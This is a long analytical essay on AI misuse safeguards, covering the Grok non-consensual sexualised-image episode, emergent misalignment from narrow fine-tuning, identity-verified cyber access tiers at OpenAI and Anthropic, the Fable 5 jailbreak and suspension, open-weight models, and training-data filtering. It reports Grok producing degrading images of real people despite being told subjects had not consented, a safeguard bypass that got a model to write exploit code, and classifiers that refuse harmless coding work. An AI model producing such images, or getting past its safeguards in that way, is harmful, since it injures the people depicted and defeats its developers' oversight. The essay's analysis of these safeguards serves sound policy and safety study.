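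The harm caused by Grok was foreseen, although defenders of broad safeguards sometimes cite it as one that nobody foresaw. X had a stated policy of "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists non-consensual intimate images as a risk. Grok's behaviour did not match the written policy, and a universal policy protects people only if it is put into practice.

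The Grok episode is better evidence that narrow rules miss closely related harms. After X blocked images of real people in bikinis, Grok produced images of them in leotards. AI Forensics also gives the example of an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which may fall outside laws on "sexually explicit" material but can still humiliate her. A rule against degrading a real person without consent would cover the bikini, leotard and hijab images.

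Such a rule is hard to apply because a photograph doesn't show whether its subject consented, as Narayanan and Kapoor found when they corrected their essay. But in the Reuters tests, reporters told Grok that their subjects had not consented and it complied anyway, so better general training could have helped.

There is little evidence on how well broad safeguards handle unforeseen harms, because nobody can write test questions for them. A developer could approximate such a test by leaving one known harm out of a model's safety training and checking whether the model still refuses to help with it. If it does, that would mean general training can extend to harms its designers never listed.

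### Projects that cross domains

An extortionist may need to break into a company, pick out its most damaging files, write the threats, find the right executives and hide the payment. A cyber classifier covers little besides the break-in, so defenders of universal policies want safeguards that make every step somewhat harder.

They are right only for some projects. If an attacker can't do without one particular step, a strong filter on that step is enough to stop the whole project. Suppose a general policy has a 20% chance of blocking each of five steps, independently. The chance that it blocks at least one is

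1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A filter that blocks the break-in 95% of the time does better alone. With the general policy still covering the other four steps, the figure becomes

1 − 0.05 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 98%

Suppose the extortionist buys stolen passwords and doesn't need the model for the break-in. The filter then doesn't help, and the general policy has a 59% chance of blocking at least one of the remaining steps. These figures are invented and assume one attempt per step, so they describe a casual offender much better than a determined one, who would try again.

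Regulators have a similar problem when a harm spans two sets of rules. Grok's images came from an AI model and spread through a social network, which EU law treats as different things. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns X's duties to protect people from illegal content and was still open at its last update on 14 October 2026. The more explicit images came from the standalone Grok service. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate that service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation.

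### When narrow training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) existing models on examples of insecure code. This also made the models' answers worse on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later experiments that produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The effect appeared in three families of open-weight models, and a very small set of added parameters was enough to cause it.

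Misalignment from narrow training spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

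The experiments don't show that a model permitted to help with one kind of harm will gradually become harmful in general, though a defender of universal policies might infer this. Training changed the parameters of the models in the experiments, but answering a user's request doesn't change a model's parameters. A developer can therefore let verified security researchers ask for exploits without setting off this effect.

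The training examples, such as insecure code and bad medical advice, were also poor help for the person who asked, whereas a penetration tester wants good help with a dangerous task. These experiments don't show whether the effects of training a model to give that kind of help would spread in the same way.

The models with emergent misalignment could still refuse direct harmful requests, which is one way they differ from jailbroken models. More refusals would therefore not necessarily prevent the problem, and a developer that tested only refusals could miss it. Anyone who trains a model further in one domain, perhaps to loosen a safeguard there, should also test its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

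### Would targeted safeguards do instead?

Critics can accept that fraud and sexual images are serious but still argue that each needs its own targeted safeguard. For sexual images, they are largely right. X's remedy was to block a specific kind of edit, and regulators are asking for more measures like this. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) told technology firms that they had only weeks left to curb the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

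The reply also greatly weakens the argument from everyday harms. Developers know about fraud and harassment and can design protections against them, though strict filters for all such harms would together cause many false refusals. Deterring casual users is a reason for a general policy only where no targeted safeguard exists yet, because a targeted safeguard should deter them just as well.

Many people can be harmed during that gap. X announced its block on revealing clothing two weeks after the surge began. The *Times* estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the first nine days. A model with a general policy against sexualising real people could have prevented about 100,000 of these images a day even if it had failed half the time. Defences further downstream were poorly suited to stopping them. X checks uploads against digital fingerprints of known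 abusive images, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file.

The strongest of these arguments for broad safeguards is the one from unforeseen harms, since nobody can build a targeted safeguard for a harm that nobody has identified. But it rests on necessity, and there is little direct evidence that general training catches such harms. The argument from cross-domain projects holds where the attacker can obtain every guarded step elsewhere, as with the stolen passwords. Emergent misalignment is a reason for developers to test the whole model after narrow training, but it doesn't help decide which requests a model should refuse.

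## Does it help to check who is asking?

General refusal training and single-subject classifiers use only the conversation. Trusted access adds outside information, such as a passport, an employer or a public record of finding flaws, which is harder to fake than a sentence claiming permission.

The check works by lowering *p*, the share of askers who mean harm. In the invented example used earlier, *p* was 1 in 10,000, an answer raised an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and a refusal cost each legitimate asker $20. Suppose a check passes 90% of legitimate security workers and 1% of people who mean harm. Among those who pass,

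p = (0.0001 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.9999 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0000011

or about 1 in 900,000. If a successful attack does $10 million of damage, refusing a verified user prevents about 11 cents of expected harm, down from $10, so the model should answer. If it does $10 billion of damage, refusing still prevents about $111, which is more than the $20 it costs. A good identity check can therefore justify help with most security work and still leave some requests that the model should refuse to everyone.

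### An early case for a supervised channel

In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued for limiting dangerous help to verified users. People could jailbreak models at the time into doing almost anything, so he asked how a company could manage catastrophic misuse without first solving that problem.

His main example was biology. The company would offer its most powerful biology help through a separate service, and users would have to submit something like a passport. This would make it hard for one person to hold several accounts and would allow the authorities to prosecute a would-be bioterrorist. The company would charge perhaps five times the normal price, so that people would use the service only when they needed it and their fees would cover the controls. It would still train the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but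 that training would only have to be reasonably robust.

When users are verified, moderate robustness can be enough because every attempt risks exposing the attacker. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting any one harmful request. Someone who needs 120 harmful answers would escape detection with probability 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. An anonymous user who gets caught can open another account, but a verified user can be identified from the passport they submitted. The scheme works much less well against someone who needs only one answer, since they would escape detection 95% of the time. The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection, but a jailbreak that evades monitoring once may evade it every time.

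*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly acknowledges that giving defenders access first may not work for a harm that a small group can carry out quickly with ordinary resources. It argues that this is very unlikely to matter for near-term misuse, because attackers still depend on physical materials that others can monitor.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic check, and what they unlock

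Both companies have built such schemes for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave Daybreak two levels, Blue and Red, in August, when many defenders faced high refusal rates.

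In April 2026, Anthropic instead gave about 50 organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. In June it released two versions of the next model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. The separate Cyber Verification Program covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the company was merging the two programmes into one with three tiers.

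| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to individuals | Blue only, for adults with a paid plan in supported regions | Defense Access only, with a paid plan |
| Checks on an individual | Government ID, customer-identity check, hardware security key | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, description of security work |
| Checks on an organisation that does offensive testing | Its cyber capabilities, intended work and identity | Proof such as certifications, accreditation or credited discoveries, plus background checks on staff |
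| Work the lower tier covers | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Much the same |
| Work the higher tiers cover | Red: exploit development and authorised security testing, with specialised models | Red Team Access: penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access: the same for systems such as power grids |
| Records | Monitoring, with no automatic right to have data deleted | Data retention and human review of automated flags, with some exemptions |

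Neither scheme removes every restriction. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in all three tiers. OpenAI warns that Red customers may still see refusals.

Anthropic tested its tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage attack exercises five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). The success rate without any safeguards is nearly the same, at 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

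OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a different test, which used requests for advanced attack work such as bypassing a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests. Blue access removes the separate cyber safeguards around that model, but the model still completed only 2.0% because its training made it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only to Red customers, completed 95.0%.

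The two tests are too different to rank the companies, but they suggest that the main barrier is the model's trained refusals at OpenAI and the classifiers at Anthropic. OpenAI's trained refusals stopped nearly all of these requests without a classifier. Opus 5.5 carried out the exercises once Anthropic relaxed its classifiers. Anthropic could therefore give a customer more help by adjusting its classifiers, while OpenAI trained another model to do so.

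OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their newest models differ more than the table shows. At the end of November 2026, verified Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but had the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Fewer refusals on those two models required Red, which individuals can't apply for, and OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, required a further approval. In early December, all of Anthropic's tiers included Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that depended on the tier. An independent researcher could therefore analyse malware with Anthropic's restricted model, but could not apply for looser safeguards on OpenAI's latest ones.

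### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed an identity check that Anthropic could not carry out. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards by prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. After learning of the researchers' report, the government applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model.

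The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the ban would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

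On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

Fable returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic sends a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users soon complained of tighter limits on coding and of refusals on basic biology. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

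### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The behaviour fell within Fable's safety margin. Anthropic distinguishes such bypasses from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour.

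If this is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have got the same output from models that stayed on sale. Meanwhile, every legitimate user lost Fable. The Commerce Department had issued the order, and Anthropic also reports that the department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong.

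Anthropic had described Fable's safeguards as the strongest it had ever applied to a model, but within three days of the launch the government had a report of a way around them. Although the first result was mild, officials could reasonably worry about what else the method might extract. The reassuring comparison with other models came later, and it came from Anthropic, which wanted its product back.

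The published evidence favours the milder view of the bypass, because none of it shows that the technique exposed an ability unique to Fable or Mythos. A short pause could still have been reasonable given the information available on 12 June. A ban by nationality is harder to defend, because an American criminal would have kept access while a foreign engineer repairing a hospital's software would have lost it.

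The new classifier is also hard to justify as a way to prevent attacks. Anthropic itself says that it blocks routine defensive work that weaker models can do, and that it interrupts more programmers. It does restore the safety margin, and it may have been necessary to get the model back.

Developers and governments had no agreed way to settle such disputes. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale for rating how severe cyber jailbreaks are, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

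| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

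On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass scores close to zero for capability gain and low for breadth. The public accounts contain too little detail to score it on the other two criteria. A low score for capability gain should arguably be enough on its own for a low severity rating, since a jailbreak that reveals nothing new isn't dangerous, even if it is famous and only one line long. Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures for the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate a power grid, as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

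The scale could make arguments about a bypass more precise, but someone still has to choose the comparison models and decide how far to push the technique. If only the developer does this, the scores will reflect its interests. IBM, a Glasswing partner, quotes its threat analyst Sophie Cunningham in *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* She supports shared standards but calls the effort "a bit of a whack-a-mole".

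### Who gets left out, and who has to wait

Identity checks favour people with employers, certificates and public track records. Neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive-testing tiers, so a skilled independent researcher may have less access than a junior tester at a large firm. Students have an even weaker claim to access. In the formula at the start of this section, they are among the 10% of legitimate users who fail the check.

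Foreign researchers' access also depends on American politics. Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among them. When the US government first relaxed its export controls, only US organisations got Mythos back. The government still helps review every new applicant for Anthropic's top tier. In the lower tiers, Anthropic considers whether a foreign legal system might compel a customer to hand over access.

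The companies' main reply is that people can benefit without having access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes firms such as Accenture and Cloudflare using the models on behalf of their customers. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free regular scans, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help those projects' maintainers. These measures should help small organizations that need their software checked, but they do little for a researcher who wants to investigate something no partner has thought of.

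Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though heavy demand is slowing Red Team decisions. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security worker whom Anthropic had approved at once says OpenAI rejected them even though they passed its identity check.

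Two such stories don't show how long the wait usually is. But two days is fast for an application and far too slow for an emergency, because the ShinyHunters affiliates took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A company therefore has to apply before it needs the help. It can also lose access after being approved. OpenAI admits that it removed some individuals' Blue access while correcting an error in its verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of success.

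### Verified accounts in the wrong hands

Verification makes some accounts more valuable to criminals, because a thief who steals a verified account gets help that an ordinary account wouldn't provide. If theft raised the share of malicious users who get through from 1% to 10%, the expected harm in the invented example would rise tenfold.

Both companies have tightened account security for this reason. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members without one return to ordinary access. Anthropic's Defense customers must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have forced the hacktivist in Anthropic's misuse report to keep finding new stolen keys.

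These measures don't stop verified people from misusing their own accounts. One extortionist claimed to have a record of legitimate bounties, which might help someone qualify for Defense Access. A well-resourced group could also set up a front company. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference, all of which a state agency could arrange. The check should work best against amateurs and against criminals who don't want their names on file.

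OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. It also warns that a model with fewer safeguards may itself do something harmful, whoever is using it. Verifying the user doesn't address that risk, and OpenAI urges customers to have risky actions reviewed automatically before the model carries them out.

Monitoring can catch some of what the entry check misses, but it reduces privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as one in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for access. A security team's prompts may describe flaws it hasn't repaired yet, so stored prompts would be valuable to an intruder. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the records in cloud systems they control. Fewer outsiders would then hold the data, though Anthropic would still need some way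 to check it for misuse.

### Who decides who is a defender?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms compete, so a developer that gives access to one and not another can affect which of them wins customers. Axios also points out that selective access lets the developers sell dangerous abilities while keeping them from the public.

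The published criteria give OpenAI and Anthropic a lot of discretion. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That rule is defensible, though many governments would dispute it.

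Someone has to decide who gets access, and the Fable episode is a reason not to leave that decision to a government department. For Red Team Access, Anthropic already relies partly on credentials it doesn't control, such as accreditation by CREST, a body that certifies security testers. Developers could reduce their discretion further by publishing reasons for rejections and letting an outside body hear appeals.

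The figures they do publish measure benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Raters have classed more than 33,000 of these as critical or high severity. The partners' total comes from 33 reports, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic's estimate that the true impact is at least five times higher. But finding a vulnerability improves security only if someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the work has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The count also doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners would have found with the public models.

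Neither company appears to have published how many people apply, how many it rejects, or how many verified accounts it later bans. The most useful figure would be the ban rate among verified accounts, compared with the rate among security workers' ordinary accounts. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether checking identity makes malicious users ninety times rarer, as in the invented example, or hardly changes their share.

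## What protection remains when a capable model can be downloaded?

Checking a user's identity prevents little harm if people who fail the check can download an equally capable model. This substitution argument applies to every safeguard on a hosted model, whether general or domain-specific. If a free model gives the same help and has no working safeguards, a refusal delays an attacker only for the time it takes to switch, as it did for the offender in Cisco's logs who moved to an unrestricted model.

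Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that routine hacking no longer requires a leading model, so governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's Talos group, adds that attackers don't need to jailbreak a model when they can pick one that doesn't refuse. He advises security teams to track how often their usual model refuses them and to keep another one ready.

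The argument holds only if the downloadable model is as capable as the hosted one and has no working safeguards. There is strong evidence that safeguards on downloadable models don't work, but the best open-weight models are still some months behind hosted ones in capability.

### Why the safeguards don't come with the model

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the safety classifiers, and the developer can't monitor their conversations or close their account. The developer can fix a jailbreak in its next release, but not in the copies people already have.

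Refusal training comes with the download because it is part of the model's parameters, but anyone who has the parameters can change them with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can consistently undo existing protections like this within several hundred training steps, or fewer. It quotes earlier research finding that refusal training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a "wrapper" to them. A model trained to refuse questions about a toxin still has its knowledge of the toxin.

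Open-weight models often have weak safeguards, so there is little to remove. When the UK AI Security Institute tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks in 2026, the safeguards barely hindered the tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found the same with a third, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which helped develop exploits without refusing.

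How much protection an open release gives up depends on how good the hosted safeguards would have been. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that its experts got past the safeguards on open-weight models far faster than those on well-defended hosted models, but about as fast as those on hosted models from less careful companies or on less protected subjects. Against an expert, losing a general safeguard that lasts ten minutes therefore makes little difference, but losing a biology safeguard that lasts for hours, and that the developer can keep repairing, matters much more.

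### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 the Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public measurement of the gap in cyber capability between open and closed models. For each open model, the Institute looked for closed models that had done about as well on the same tests, then counted the months between their release dates.

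One main test consisted of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

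The Institute concludes from these results that recent open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not at the frontier.

The tests have other limits. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and the simulated network had no defenders. The Institute did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated their ability. It warns against drawing conclusions about any capability other than cyber, so the figure can't be used for biology. It also says the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

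Switching can also save an attacker money. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. An attacker may not need powerful hardware, because other companies rent out access to open models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it outscores the closed model in just 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required the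 open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

Open models may be more than six months behind closed ones. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on, and that developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

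Epoch AI also has an index for cybersecurity, which it first built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model on that index in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

| Estimate | Capability | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
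| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, December 2025, from other groups' data | General | 4–8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |

A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the American models by a wide margin. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model therefore gets a worse tool for the hardest work, such as exploiting a well-defended browser. The substitution argument already holds for phishing emails and ordinary malware, because a model from seven months ago is good enough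 to write them.

### What the delay is for

The main reply to the substitution argument is that a delay is useful if defenders use it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts that restrictions can't keep a dangerous capability out of reach forever. Although the best models cost more and more to build, any fixed level of performance quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of performance, so it may need a world-class computing centre at first but only a gaming computer a couple of years later. A government that tried to contain that capability indefinitely would have to watch more and more people, and its efforts would become less effective.

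The adaptation buffer is the time before the capability spreads, and Toner wants governments to use it to build defences that work whichever model the attacker has. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread with modest restrictions, such as keeping the leading models private for some months, and by forecasting capabilities earlier so that defenders start sooner.

This gives the safeguards on hosted models a narrower purpose, which is to prevent misuse until open models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute defended them on the same grounds in December 2025. But an attacker who can jailbreak a hosted model in its first week has no reason to wait for an open one, so the safeguards delay each attacker only for as long as they hold against that attacker. Most attackers may have to wait for an open model in biology, where the safeguards last longest, but a skilled attacker may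 not have to in cybersecurity.

The other weakness is that defenders may be too slow. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated and says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point. A defence that takes a year to build may then last a long time, but the hospital is exposed during that year. Toner herself worries that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

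The US government doesn't appear to control when the buffer ends either. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary White House framework provides for cyber risk reviews of some closed models but so far doesn't cover open ones.

### From January to June

Suppose that in January a hosted model becomes the first to find serious flaws in common software and write working exploits for them. An open-weight model matches it at the start of June. Defenders have about 150 days to prepare, and their list of tasks might look like this.

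| To be finished by June | Who has to do it | What could delay it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the flaws that the January model can find | Software companies and volunteer maintainers | Too many flaws and too few people |
| Install the repairs | Hospitals, businesses, households | Updates interrupt work |
| Disconnect or replace machines that can't be updated | Power companies, hospitals, factories | Cost |
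| Check unusual payments more strictly | Banks | Delays for honest customers |
| If the model also helps with pathogens, screen DNA orders for the sequences involved | DNA manufacturers | Sellers that don't take part |

The number of flaws that users are protected from by June is roughly

F = k × (G − A − L)

where *k* is the number of flaws that maintainers repair each day, *G* is the gap in days, *A* is the delay before defenders get access to the new model, and *L* is the time users take to install a repair. Suppose the model can find 10,000 serious flaws, maintainers repair 60 a day, defenders get access at once and users take 30 days. Then F = 60 × (150 − 0 − 30) = 7,200, and 2,800 flaws are still open when anyone can download the tool that finds them.

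With the same invented figures, a four-month gap would protect users from 5,400 flaws, and a seven-month gap would protect them from all 10,000. The measured gap is uncertain enough that defenders might or might not finish in time. If slow vetting made defenders wait 60 days for trusted access, users would be protected from 3,600 flaws instead of 7,200.

The biological version of the list is harder to finish. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing broad-spectrum antivirals, but only as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert. A new drug is unlikely to be ready in five months. Such preparations have to start before the capability arrives, based on a forecast, and Toner thought in 2025 that there was already enough warning about models helping novices make known pathogens.

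### Leaving the dangerous material out

If safeguards added after training are easy to remove, a developer could instead try not to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The researchers filtered the training text in up to two stages. The first stage searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", and flagged the roughly 8% that contained too many of them. The simplest version discarded every flagged document. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

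To measure the effect, the team used multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Guessing among the four options scores 25%, and the team had trained the unfiltered model until it reached 50%. The filtered models had little of this knowledge, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. A virologist might still notice a difference, because the team deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual words and phrases instead, since discarding whole documents can remove a lot of good text.

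The filtered models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on that scale would be a serious obstacle for an amateur, who would have to collect the text and pay for the computing. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the team trained each model, and a well-resourced group could do much more retraining than the test covered.

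An attacker can get around the filter more easily by supplying the missing material while using the model. The filtered models had not learned the dangerous facts, but they could still reason with them when a document or a search tool provided them. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. However, none of the defences the team tested held up when an attacker combined retraining with supplied documents. Filtering should therefore work best against novices who don't know what to look for, and least well where the dangerous facts are easy to find online.

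Later work suggests that developers can strengthen filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. While training a model on filtered text, they regularly added steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The result also confirms that retraining can undo filtering. Stronger suppression somewhat damaged the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, though this trade-off improved with model size.

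*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but leading models are far larger. It is also unclear whether results from chatbots apply to models that work directly on genomes and proteins, though developers of those models already rely on filtering. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms.

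Filtering training data is a domain-specific safeguard, and the only one discussed here that still works reasonably well after a model is downloaded. It is practical only when the model can do without the removed text. That may be true of some virology text, but it is hard to see how a developer could remove the knowledge behind cyberattacks and still have a model that can repair software.

### Checks outside the model

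The remaining safeguards don't depend on the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper urges governments to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

Screening DNA orders is the standard example in biology. Someone who wants a dangerous virus and can't get a sample may have to order pieces of its DNA from a manufacturer. The manufacturer can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the plan came from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook.

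Screening is weak if some manufacturers don't do it. If nine manufacturers in ten screen perfectly, they catch 90% of buyers who choose at random, but a determined buyer can go to the tenth. Voluntary refusals have the same problem, so it matters a great deal whether the law requires screening. Toner's model for such a law is the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

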